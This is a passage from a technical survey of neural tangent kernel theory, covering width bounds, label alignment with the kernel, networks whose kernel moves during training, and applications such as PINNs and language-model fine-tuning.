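With n = 16 and λ∞ = 0.05 this is 4.7 × 10¹⁵. The power of n is lower than in Du and colleagues' theorem because tanh is smooth, which lets Zhu bound each entry separately and multiply by n. Du and colleagues can only bound the sum of all n² entries.

Much of the remaining size comes from the proof rather than the network. For the same 16 inputs with λ0 = 0.05, the width condition from the previous section's Hessian argument requires about 5 × 10¹¹ neurons, ten thousand times fewer. Even that width allows for a very unlikely case where one output weight moves the full radius of the ball, about 25, while the others stay fixed.

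Zhu improves the concentration step. The matrix Bernstein inequality requires a bound on the total variance of the neuron pairs' contributions to the kernel. The usual bound comes from assuming that every pair always deviates by the largest possible amount. In Zhu's normalisation, this gives a variance of 4n² for n inputs, or 1,024 when n = 16. A pair comes close to this deviation only if it responds strongly to all the inputs at once, and few pairs do. Zhu estimated the variance from 400,000 random weight vectors and got values between 16 and 26.

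With the smaller variance, the width that keeps the starting kernel within 0.3 of its limit falls from about 400,000 to between 7,500 and 11,200 for 16 inputs, a factor of 36 to 53. For 32 inputs it falls from 1.7 million to between 14,200 and 18,300, a factor of 94 to 121. But an error of 0.3 is several times larger than λ∞, so it does not guarantee that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero. That requires an error of about λ∞/2. The smaller variance then reduces the width by a similar factor, but 16 inputs still need between 550,000 and 1.4 million neurons.

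The sharper variance bound is classical. Writing the inequality in Lean with the variance as an explicit input showed that the usual choice is loose. Zhu has not yet built the sharper bound into the main theorem, and doing so would not change the total width required, because the drift determines it.

### Why some labels train faster than others

For real data the smallest eigenvalue, which sets the guaranteed rate, is tiny. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* compares the resulting bound with the actual loss of a five-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 steps. The loss falls quickly while the bound stays almost flat.

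Arora and colleagues had already identified what the bound leaves out. They wanted to explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones, as Zhang and co-workers had observed in 2016. Arora and colleagues prove that if the outputs start near zero and the network is wide enough, the residual after k steps has length

√( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2k) (vᵢ·y)² ),

up to an error ε, where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K∞. This is the exact solution for a constant kernel, now with a guarantee for a network of finite width. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues train fast.

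To test this, they trained networks with 10,000 neurons on 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) and, separately, of CIFAR. They used three sets of labels: the true ones, random ones, and the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue, which is the worst case. The true labels had large components along the top eigenvectors, and the random labels had nearly equal components along all of them. Training was fastest on the true labels and extremely slow on the worst-case ones. The networks were far narrower than the theorem requires, since n⁷ alone is 10²⁸ here, but their loss curves still followed the predicted order.

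### How strongly labels align with the kernel

The 2026 paper on label alignment measures the relationship along the whole spectrum. It plots the squared label component (vᵢ·y)² against λᵢ on logarithmic scales, for fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 512 neurons and for convolutional networks. Apart from the top few eigenvalues, the points lie near a line of slope 2, so the squared component is roughly proportional to λᵢ². When the initial residual replaces the labels, the slope is about 1. Each point is an average over 500 batches, which are limited to 100 images because the smallest eigenvalues of larger matrices are hard to compute accurately. The pattern persists during training and also appears on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet.

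The slope of 2 could come from pairs of nearby inputs. For a ReLU network and two inputs separated by a small angle θ, the smaller eigenvalue is proportional to θ, and the squared component of the labels along its eigenvector is (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If similar inputs have similar labels, so that |y₁ − y₂| is at most proportional to θ, this squared component is at most of order θ², the order of the eigenvalue squared. The paper extends the argument to larger datasets that contain such a pair.

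This argument gives only an upper bound on the components, since two equal labels give a component of exactly zero. The exponent also depends on the activation. With a smooth activation, the smaller eigenvalue is proportional to θ², and the same argument gives a slope of 1. For the initial residual of a ReLU network, the argument would give a slope of 2 again if the untrained network's outputs vary as smoothly as the labels, so the measured slope of 1 still has no derivation.

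The paper then takes the alignment of the residual as an assumption. If every squared component (vᵢ·r(0))² lies between c₁λᵢ and c₂λᵢ, the loss after t steps lies, up to an error of ε/2, between ½c₁ and ½c₂ times

tr[(I − ηK)^(2t) K] = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t) λᵢ.

The error still decays slowly in directions with small λᵢ, but each term carries a factor λᵢ, so these directions contribute little to the initial error. The paper derives both an upper and a lower bound this way, so the upper bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of c₂/c₁.

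The table shows how the fraction of the loss that remains depends on the residual, for a made-up kernel with 1,000 eigenvalues (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to one millionth) and a step size of 1. The three cases, in order, are the worst case, a residual spread evenly over the eigenvectors (as with random labels), and an aligned residual.

| Steps | Worst case | Evenly spread residual | Aligned residual |
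|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.998% | 99.3% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 97.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 92.3% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 77.0% | 0.32% |

Over this range, the aligned loss falls roughly like 1/√t rather than exponentially, fast at first and then ever more slowly. For eigenvalues that decay like i^(−q), the paper derives a training time to reach loss ε of order ε^(−q/(q−1)) log(1/ε)/η or n^q log(1/ε)/η, whichever is smaller. The standard bound always gives the second. With q = 2, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants, the factors multiplying log(1/ε)/η are 10⁴ in the paper's bound and 10⁸ in the standard one.

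In the experiments, the trace formula follows the real loss closely. The fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, and the convolutional ones on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. All runs used full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and the formula used the kernel at initialisation. The agreement is good evidence for the alignment but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the theorem's assumption also covers the top few eigenvalues, where the measured pattern breaks down, and because the theorem requires a smooth network, while the experiments used ReLU.

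Nor does the theorem free the width from the smallest eigenvalue. It requires m to be at least of order

n R^(6L+2)/(λmin² ε²),

up to logarithms, where L is the number of hidden layers and R is proportional to 1/λmin. With five hidden layers, the width grows like the 34th power of 1/λmin, so an eigenvalue of 0.1 contributes a factor of 10³⁴. Most of this exponent comes from the factor R^(3L) in Liu and colleagues' Hessian bound. The networks whose loss the formula tracks have at most 512 neurons in a hidden layer.

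## Wide networks whose kernel moves, and why many still converge

Width alone does not keep the kernel constant. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes a linear output layer, hidden layers that are all wide, a fixed depth and the NTK parameterisation. It covers only parameters in a fixed ball, and large training steps can move them outside it. If one of these conditions fails, the kernel of an arbitrarily wide network can change by a large fraction of its size. Many such networks still reach zero training loss, because the convergence argument only needs the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to stay bounded away from zero.

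### A non-linear function on the output

Let f be a very wide network with a linear output layer. Liu and colleagues apply a smooth non-linear function φ to its output and fit φ(f) to the labels. The gradient of φ(f) is φ′(f)∇f, so the new kernel is

K̃(x, z) = φ′(f(x)) φ′(f(z)) K(x, z).

The old kernel K barely changes in a ball of fixed radius, but the slopes φ′ change because training has to move the outputs from their starting values to the labels, and that distance does not shrink with width.

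Take φ(z) = z + ½ sin z, whose slope 1 + ½ cos z always lies between ½ and 3/2. Suppose f starts at 0 on an input with label π. Since φ(π) = π, training has to move f from 0 to π. The slope then falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and K̃(x, x) falls from 2.25 K(x, x) to 0.25 K(x, x), a ninefold drop however wide the network is. With label 2π, the slope would return to 1.5 at the end, so comparing only the first and last kernels would miss the drop in between.

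The Hessian of φ(f) has two parts:

H̃ = φ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + φ′(f) H.

The second part, which contains the Hessian H of f, shrinks like 1/√m, but the first part has spectral norm |φ″(f)| ‖∇f‖², which does not shrink. For the two-layer tanh network with fixed output weights and an input of length 1, ‖∇f‖² is about 0.46. At f = π/2, where φ″ is −½, the first part therefore has norm about 0.23 at any width, while the second has norm at most 0.0077 at width 10,000.

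Liu and colleagues write that the first part is always of order 1 if φ is not linear. But it can vanish at single points, and here it vanishes at the start because φ″(0) = 0. Chizat and colleagues' number κ, computed from the derivatives at the starting point, would therefore be tiny even though the network's kernel is about to fall ninefold. Their theorem avoids this problem by using bounds on the derivatives in a neighbourhood of the start.

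To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 60 points on a line, drawn from three classes centred at 0, 10 and −10, each with standard deviation 1. The networks had three outputs, which were left linear, passed through softmax, or passed through swish, the function z/(1 + e^(−0.1z)). Gradient descent ran until the loss fell below 0.0001. At each of six widths from 30 to 1,000,000, they recorded the largest change in the kernel matrix during training, relative to its starting size, and averaged it over ten runs.

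As the width grew, the change in the kernel shrank towards zero with linear outputs but stayed large with softmax or swish outputs. At width 10,000, the kernel of the linear-output network hardly moved during the whole run, while the other kernels moved far from their starting values.

The softmax comparison is the most informative because the linear and softmax networks shared the same parameters throughout. Liu and colleagues trained a single network with cross-entropy and measured the kernel of its output before and after the softmax layer. The weights moved equally far in both cases, so how far they moved cannot explain why the linear network's kernel stayed constant and the softmax network's did not.

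The comparison also shows that whether the kernel moves can depend on whether the final function counts as part of the network or part of the loss. Plenk and colleagues count softmax as part of the loss, which leaves a linear output layer and a nearly constant kernel. If softmax counts as part of the network, the kernel moves, but gradient descent takes the same steps. The same holds for any φ, because fitting φ(f) with the squared loss is the same as fitting f with the loss ½(φ(f) − y)².

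### A narrow layer inside a wide network

Such a relabelling does not help when the non-linear step is in the middle of the network, as in a network with a bottleneck (a narrow layer between wide ones). Liu and colleagues analyse a network with three hidden layers, of widths m, 1 and m. The wide layers use the activation z²/2, the bottleneck neuron has no activation, and all parameters are initialised from a standard normal distribution.

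For the input x = 1, the bottleneck neuron computes the number

g = (1/√m) Σᵢ bᵢ aᵢ²/2,

where the aᵢ are the first layer's weights and the bᵢ the second layer's. The layers above it turn g into the output

f = ½ S g², with S = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ uⱼ²,

where the uⱼ lead out of the bottleneck and the vⱼ are the output weights. Both g and S are sums of m independent random terms divided by √m, so their typical sizes, about 0.87 and 1.73, do not depend on the width.

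The lower half of the network is a wide network with output g, and the upper half applies a function to g whose curvature, S, stays the same size as the width grows. The Hessian of f therefore contains the term S∇g∇gᵀ, which has the same form as φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ. When S and g have their typical sizes, the full Hessian has norm about 4.9 at any large width, and the squared length of the gradient is also about 4.9.

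Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds with high probability. For x = 1 and infinite width, the Hessian's norm is at least

(√3/8) C₁δ³

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where C₁ is a positive constant that they do not specify. For 90% probability, δ is 0.05 and δ³ is about 0.0001, so the guarantee is weak, but it does not fade as the width grows. (The printed bound has an extra factor x². At fixed parameters this network's output is proportional to x⁴, so for other inputs C₁ has to depend on x.)

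The theorem covers any point within distance R of the start, but it is safest to read it as covering each fixed displacement separately. It cannot hold at all points of a large ball at once, because the Hessian is zero wherever S and g are both zero. Changing the bᵢ and vⱼ is enough to reach such a point, which is only about 1.4 away when S and g have typical size. These zeros do not make the kernel constant, because the Hessian is still of order 1 at and around the start.

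For the experiment, Liu and colleagues used ReLU networks with three hidden layers, the same 60 points and the cross-entropy loss. The first and third layers had 10,000 neurons each, and the second, the bottleneck, had between 3 and 1,000. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck width. Their theorem on the narrowest hidden layer gives this rate as an upper bound, so the bound describes the behaviour here quite well.

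### Depth that grows with width

The constant-kernel theorems fix the number of layers and then let the width grow. The constants in them depend heavily on depth. In Liu and colleagues' Hessian bound, the main constant is

L(L²ℓ^(2L) + Lℓ^L + 1)

for L hidden layers, where ℓ bounds how much a single layer can stretch a change in its input. With ten layers and ℓ = 3, it is about 3.5 × 10¹². An upper bound of this size does not show that the kernel of a deep network moves, only that the theorem has nothing useful to say unless the width is enormous.

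A direct calculation shows that depth does matter. Take a deep ReLU network in which each activation carries a factor √2, so that the average squared length of the vector of activations stays the same from layer to layer. The squared length at one layer equals that of the layer below times a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. The factors of different layers are independent, so after L layers the relative variance is

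(1 + 5/m)^L − 1,

which is close to e^(5L/m) − 1. The squared length at the last hidden layer, divided by the width, is the output weights' contribution to K(x, x). This contribution therefore varies between random starts by an amount that depends on L/m and not on the width alone.

| Hidden layers, each of width 1,000 | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 80% |
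| 1,000 | 1,200% |

In the last row a few networks with huge values dominate the mean, and a typical network has only about 8% of it.

Depth also makes the kernel change more during training. The gradient for each layer's weights depends on the weights of all the other layers, so a step that updates every layer changes each gradient through all the others at once. In 2019 Hanin and Nica proved for ReLU networks that both the relative spread of K(x, x) at initialisation and the average change in K(x, x) from the first training step grow exponentially in the ratio of depth to width. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel still depends on the random initialisation and still changes during training.

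A network with one neuron per layer and no activation function is the extreme case. Its output is the input times the product of its L weights. With 50 standard normal weights, the product is typically about 10⁻¹⁴, so the gradient is nearly zero and training starts very slowly. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) cites a proof that gradient descent on such networks can take time exponential in the depth.

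### Steps too large for the starting kernel

Constancy in a ball says nothing about parameters that leave the ball, and large steps can drive them out. A two-layer network without an activation function shows how. For a single example with input 1 and label 0, let

f = (1/√m) Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ,

and train both sets of weights. The kernel is a single number, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which is about 2 at the start. The residual is f itself, and multiplying out one step of gradient descent with step size η gives the exact updates

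f → f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m),

λ → λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

While f is of order 1, all terms with f²/m are tiny in a wide network, so the kernel stays nearly constant and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 2, f shrinks to zero.

If ηλ is between 2 and 4, f changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step until f² is comparable to m and the neglected terms become significant. The kernel then shrinks, because ηλ − 4 is negative. Once ηλ is well below 2, f starts to shrink too, and training converges with a much smaller kernel than it began with. If ηλ is above 4, both f and the kernel grow, and training diverges.

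The table follows the updates from f = 1 and λ = 2 with η = 1.5, so that ηλ = 3.

| Width | Loss at the start | Largest loss | Step at which it occurs | Kernel at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | about 1,600 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | about 184,000 | 10 | 0.12 |

Greater width delays the change in the kernel by a few steps but doesn't prevent it. For the output to reach order √m, the weights must move a distance of order √m, which takes them far outside any fixed ball.

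Lewkowycz and colleagues analysed this model in 2020 and named the effect the catapult. They also trained practical networks on images and saw the loss jump early in training, followed by a lasting fall in the kernel's largest eigenvalue. The convergence theorems with finite steps do not cover this kind of training, because they require a step size too small for the loss to rise.

### Scalings that keep the kernel moving

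The same two-layer model shows what the output factor does when the steps are small. Under gradient flow with a general label and residual r, the output changes at the rate −λr and the kernel at the rate −4fr/m. It follows that λ² − 4f²/m never changes. If the network starts with output 0 and λ = 2, then

λ = 2√(1 + f²/m)

at all times. Fitting the label 3 with 10,000 neurons raises the kernel by 0.045%.

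Now replace the output factor 1/√m by 1/m, and multiply the step size by m so that training proceeds at the same speed. The kernel, with this factor m included, becomes

λ = 2√(1 + f²),

which does not contain the width. Fitting the label 3 raises it from 2 to 6.3 in a network of any size. The factor 1/m gives the mean-field scaling described earlier.

Yang and Hu studied such scalings for networks of any depth in 2020. They found that if training at infinite width is stable and changes the output at all, it either follows a fixed kernel or changes the hidden representations, but not both. Under the maximal update parameterisation, the hidden representations change.

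In the toy model, the formula shows that λ never falls below 2, so the residual shrinks at least as fast as it would if the kernel stayed at its starting value.

### Convergence when the kernel moves

The convergence proof uses a small Hessian only to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix above some positive μ in a ball that contains the training path. Any other way of guaranteeing this bound would also work.

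For φ(f) the proof takes two lines. Let K(w) be the kernel matrix of f, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries φ′(f(xᵢ)). The kernel matrix of φ(f) is then DK(w)D. Suppose K(w) has smallest eigenvalue at least μ, and |φ′| is at least ρ, a positive number. For any vector c,

cᵀDKDc ≥ μ‖Dc‖² ≥ μρ²‖c‖².

The smallest eigenvalue of the new kernel matrix is therefore at least μρ², so the PL* theorem gives convergence to zero loss. In their optimisation paper, Liu and colleagues apply the same argument to any smooth transformation of the output vector whose matrix of derivatives has a bounded inverse, and to a change of variables in the parameters under a similar condition.

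For a wide enough network, Liu and colleagues obtain the bound

L(w₍ₜ₎) ≤ (1 − ημρ²)^t L(w₀)

after t steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size η. With φ(z) = z + ½ sin z, ρ is ½, so the guaranteed rate is a quarter of the rate for f alone. The example with label π shows how the actual speed compares. Let K(x, x) be 1 and the network infinitely wide, and measure how long gradient flow needs to bring the error down to 1% of its starting value. The starting kernel, 2.25, would do it in about 2.0 units of time if it stayed constant. The guarantee, based on the smallest possible slope, promises 18.4. The true time is 11.6. The kernel at the start is a poor guide to this network's training, but the network still converges exponentially.

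A non-linear output makes the theorem's conditions somewhat stricter. The gradient may be smaller, so the path can be 1/ρ times longer and the ball has to be larger. For the same initial error, the width condition derived earlier from the Hessian bound then requires 1/ρ² times the width, or 4 times in the example. The largest step size the theorem allows also falls, from 1 to about 0.26 in the example, because the curvature term in the step-size limit no longer vanishes at large width.

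### Softmax, swish and the outputs that training reaches

The condition |φ′| ≥ ρ excludes both functions in Liu and colleagues' experiment. For two classes, softmax reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope at output probability p is p(1 − p). This slope tends to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no positive ρ works for every z.

With more classes, the kernel matrix also has a zero eigenvalue for every training example, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and no change of the parameters can raise all of them together. These zero eigenvalues do not prevent convergence if each example's labels also add up to 1, because the residual then has no component along the corresponding eigenvectors.

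Swish fails instead because it is not monotone. With the constant 0.1 from the experiment, it reaches its minimum of about −2.8 at z = −12.8. Suppose a single example has label 1 and f starts below −12.8. The slope of swish is negative there, so gradient flow raises the output by lowering f. As f goes to minus infinity, the output tends to 0 and never gets near the label.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a weaker condition, which requires the slope to be at least ρ only at the values of f that the network reaches. For swish and the labels 0 and 1, a network whose outputs f stay between 0 and 1.83 satisfies this with ρ = ½. Swish maps these two values to 0 and 1, and its slope between them ranges from 0.5 to 0.59.

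Checking the weaker condition before training requires some information about the path training will follow. Gradient flow never raises the squared loss, so no output can ever be further from its label than ‖r(0)‖, the length of the starting residual. If φ is tanh, the condition holds when |yᵢ| + ‖r(0)‖ is below 1 for every example, because all the outputs φ(f) then stay away from ±1, where the slope of tanh vanishes. But ‖r(0)‖ usually grows like the square root of the number of examples, so with many examples this check fails unless the network starts close to its labels.

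Softmax cannot output exactly 0 or 1 unless f is infinite, so no theorem proving that the loss reaches zero can apply to a softmax network with such labels. The softmax network in the experiment still trained until its cross-entropy was below 0.0001. The pre-softmax kernel explains this better than the post-softmax kernel, because the gradient of the cross-entropy changes f through the pre-softmax kernel, which was nearly constant.

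### Conditioning through a bottleneck

A bottleneck network consists of two networks, one feeding the other. If a lower network with output q feeds an upper network h, Liu and colleagues show that the kernel matrix of the whole is

K_h + J_h K_q J_hᵀ.

Here K_h is the kernel matrix of the upper network, evaluated on the lower network's outputs for the training inputs. K_q is the kernel matrix of the lower network, and J_h contains the derivatives of the upper network with respect to its inputs. Neither term has negative eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of their sum is at least that of K_h.

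The inputs to the lower network are fixed, but the inputs to the upper one change as the lower one trains. Using this bound therefore requires knowing that the upper network stays well conditioned on every output the lower network might produce. That can fail with a single bottleneck neuron. If two training inputs give that neuron the same value, the upper network computes the same output for both, and K_h has a zero eigenvalue.

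The second term may then still keep the kernel positive definite. For a single bottleneck neuron, J_h is a diagonal matrix, and J_h K_q J_hᵀ has the same form as DK(w)D. It is positive definite if the lower network's kernel matrix is positive definite and the upper network's slope is nonzero at every bottleneck value. Training can then separate the two inputs by changing the lower network. The formula shows that a moving kernel need not be degenerate, though it does not by itself prove that a bottleneck network converges.

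### Transformers with infinitely many layers and heads

*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a transformer architecture whose kernel moves even at infinite width. A transformer represents its input as vectors called tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplies it by a trainable "value" matrix, and adds the result to the token. The weights of the average also depend on trainable parameters.

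Their model consists only of attention layers, with the key matrix held fixed. It averages over heads, so the mean-field factor 1/m applies to heads instead of neurons. The number of layers is also infinite, so a differential equation describes how the tokens change with depth. Each layer has its own tangent kernel, and λ(t) is the average over depth of these kernels' smallest eigenvalues at training time t.

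Their first result is the PL* argument in this setting. Suppose that λ(t) stays above a positive number λ throughout training and that the parameters remain bounded on average. Gradient flow then converges, and with N training examples the loss is at most

e^(−Cλt/N) L(0),

where the constant C depends on the bound on the parameters. The weakness is that nobody can check the assumption before training, although Barboni and colleagues point out that one could monitor the eigenvalues numerically while training runs.

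Their second result requires conditions only at initialisation. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue at initialisation, averaged over depth, of the part of the kernel that comes from the value matrices. If λ₀ is positive and the initial loss is below Cλ₀³/N³, gradient flow converges exponentially.

The cube comes from comparing two distances. Barboni and colleagues show that λ₀ can fall by half only if the parameters move at least a distance of order λ₀/N. The PL* inequality limits the path length to order √(L(0)N/λ₀). The path is shorter than the distance needed to halve λ₀ when L(0) is below a constant times λ₀³/N³. In the proof for ordinary wide networks, the width makes the allowed distance large. Here it does not, so the starting loss must be small enough to keep the path short.

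This requirement is severe, since doubling the number of examples at the same λ₀ means the starting loss has to be eight times smaller. Barboni and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive for many kinds of token distribution if the value matrices start at zero, a common choice in practice. But the network then passes its tokens through unchanged, so its starting loss depends only on how far the targets are from the input tokens. The theorem therefore applies only to tasks whose targets are already close to the inputs.

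### Wide shallow models without a kernel condition

The theorem of Petit and colleagues makes no assumption about the tangent kernel. It covers models that average many small units, each linear in its output weights: two-layer networks with activations such as tanh, sigmoid or swish, and single attention layers with many heads. An earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach (2018) covers activations such as ReLU that scale exactly with their input. Petit and colleagues also correct one of its proofs for bounded activations.

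At infinite width, the network's state is a distribution of units, and gradient flow moves this distribution. Petit and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, if the distribution converges, its limit is a global minimiser of the loss. Convergence here means that the root-mean-square distance the units would have to travel to reach the limiting distribution goes to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the distribution converges to one that does not minimise the loss. Since the loss is convex as a function of the network's outputs, adding units of some kind would lower it. The proof constructs a region of such units, called an escape region. While the distribution stays near the supposed limit, units in this region remain there and their output weights keep growing in size. The starting distribution covers the whole parameter space, so a positive fraction of the units lies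 in the region. The average squared output weight then grows without bound, which is impossible if the distribution converges.

This avoids the tangent kernel, but the theorem gives no convergence rate and assumes that the flow converges instead of proving it. At finite width, it shows only that a wide enough network gets within any chosen distance of the lowest possible loss, with no formula for the required width.

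The constructions of escape regions also need conditions that are hard to check. Two of the three versions for two-layer networks assume that the inputs have a distribution with a density, which excludes a finite training set. The third allows finite data, but it requires a certain function of the remaining error to have a well-behaved local maximum for every parameter distribution that is not a minimiser.

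Wide two-layer networks with fixed output weights and the squared loss can converge at an exponential rate under the mean-field scaling if the training inputs are linearly independent. Petit and colleagues cite this 2022 result by Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna. Chatterjee's theorem also requires linearly independent inputs, so both results allow no more examples than input dimensions.

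## How the argument is used and how well it fits trained networks

A convergence proof needs the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to stay positive, but the matrix itself may change. Most other uses of the tangent kernel require more, because they predict the result of training from the kernel at initialisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the kernel matrix at the current parameters, which exists for any network, directly controls the decay of the training error. The kernel at initialisation, or its infinite-width limit, can replace this matrix only if the kernel stays nearly constant during training.

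### Replacing a trained network by kernel regression

If the kernel is constant, training to zero loss moves the parameters by JᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀), where f₀ is the vector of starting outputs on the training inputs. The output at a new input x therefore ends at

f(x) = f(w₀; x) + k(x)·K⁻¹(y − f₀),

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. The formula contains no training time and no parameters other than the starting ones. It needs a constant kernel, and also a positive smallest eigenvalue, since otherwise K has no inverse.

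The formula is easy to evaluate for a single training example. Suppose an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network has fixed output weights and an initial output of zero everywhere, and is trained on one input of length 1 with label 1. At another unit input at an angle θ to the first, the trained network outputs cos θ · (π − θ)/π. This is 0.72 at 30 degrees, 0.33 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees.

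The method's first large test came in 2019, when Arora, Du and colleagues computed the infinite-width kernel of a convolutional network in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. Kernel regression with it classified about 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, a record for a pure kernel method. This was roughly 6 percentage points below the corresponding finite network trained without extras such as batch normalisation, which showed that the fixed kernel does not capture everything the trained network does.

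Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran later measured how test error falls as the training set grows. They found realistic settings in which networks improve at a faster power-law rate than their kernels at initialisation, so the kernel becomes a worse approximation to the network as data is added. For example, if the network's error falls like n^(−0.3) and the kernel's like n^(−0.2), going from 10,000 to a million examples increases the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's by a factor of 1.6.

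Some recent applications assume a fixed kernel. Data Shapley values rate each training example by its average effect on performance over many subsets of the training data, which would normally mean retraining the network on every subset. With a fixed kernel, each retraining reduces to solving a linear system. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) assumes that the network stays close to its linearisation throughout training, and its results apply to a real network only to the extent that this holds.

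### What a network learns first

A constant kernel also determines the order of learning, since the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this is a reason to stop training early. If the useful part of the labels lies along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and the noise is spread over all of them, the network fits the useful part first.

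For the two ReLU inputs 0.1 radians apart, gradient descent shrinks the sum of the errors quickly and the difference slowly, so stopping early can limit how much label noise the network fits. Suppose the true value is 1 at both inputs, but noise has changed the labels to 1.2 and 0.8. Starting from outputs of zero, gradient descent with step size 1 reaches about 1.03 and 0.97 after ten steps, an error of about 0.03 at each input. After 249 steps it has fitted 99% of the noise, and the outputs are about 1.2 and 0.8, an error of about 0.2. If the labels were correct, however, stopping after ten steps would miss most of the difference between the two values.

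This use needs a constant kernel, or at least constant leading eigenvectors, but the kernel need not be well-conditioned, because the small eigenvalues keep the network from fitting noise. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* provides a partial check. Its formula matched real loss curves, and the labels stayed aligned with the large eigenvalues even as the kernel moved. The predicted order of learning may therefore be roughly right even where the exact rates are not.

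### Networks that solve differential equations

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents the unknown solution u(x) of a differential equation. One part of its training loss measures how far u is from the required boundary values, and the other measures how far u is from satisfying the equation at sample points in the interior. Such networks often fail to train, and *When and why PINNs fail to train* (Wang, Yu and Perdikaris, 2020) uses the tangent kernel to explain why.

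When a network u is trained to solve a differential equation, its boundary errors and equation errors can be put into a single residual vector r. The usual derivation then gives dr/dt = −Kr, where K has four blocks. For the equation u″ = g, the boundary block contains inner products of the gradients of u with respect to the parameters, and the equation block contains inner products of the gradients of u″. The other two blocks couple the boundary and equation errors. This holds for any architecture and any differential operator.

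A simple model shows how the two blocks can differ in size. Suppose u contains the term c·sin(kx) with a trainable coefficient c. The derivative of u with respect to c is sin(kx), and that of u″ is −k² sin(kx). The coefficient's contribution to the equation block is therefore k⁴ times its contribution to the boundary block at comparable points. For k = 4π, which gives two full waves between 0 and 1, k⁴ is about 25,000.

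The step size in gradient descent must stay below 2/λmax, where λmax is the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which is set by the equation block. If λmax is 25,000 and the boundary error lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, a step size of 1/25,000 needs about 115,000 steps to reduce that error to 1%. Meanwhile, the network satisfies the equation almost everywhere but with the wrong boundary values.

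Wang and colleagues propose multiplying each part of the loss by a weight calculated from the kernel's eigenvalues, and adjusting the weights during training so that both parts fall at similar speeds. They also prove that the kernel stays constant for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, assuming that the parameters and the loss stay bounded throughout training. The diagnosis depends only on the conditioning of the kernel at the current parameters, so it doesn't require that theorem.

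### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a new task, often with few examples. The starting parameters are not random, so the theorems about wide random networks don't apply directly. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) give a different reason for the kernel to stay constant in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They assume that wider pretrained models come closer to solving the task before fine-tuning, so that the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero as the width grows. Under this assumption, they prove that the model behaves like its linearisation during fine-tuning in the limit of large width. In terms of Chizat and colleagues' κ, the starting error becomes small.

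A prompt can make this assumption more plausible. To classify a film review, for example, one can append "It was" and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible", which is close to the fill-in-the-blank task it was pretrained on. Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a language model of about 125 million parameters. They used 16 or 64 training examples per class and repeated each experiment on five random training sets. The table compares the test accuracy of fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent and kernel regression for 64 examples per class.

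| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Film review sentiment (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to the prompts. The TREC prompt, for example, is only a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. Without any prompt, the kernel scored up to 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was 3 points with a prompt.

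Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the kernel was constant, so they tested this directly. A task passed the linearisation test if the linearised model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. It passed the fixed-features test if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2. They judged that the kernel can solve 12 of the 14 tasks, and that eight of these consistently show both properties. On AG News the kernel performed well, although fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, did not follow it. They chose the thresholds by hand, and the thresholds are generous. A kernel whose entries all nearly tripled would pass the second test, although it would not be constant in the sense of the wide-network theorems.

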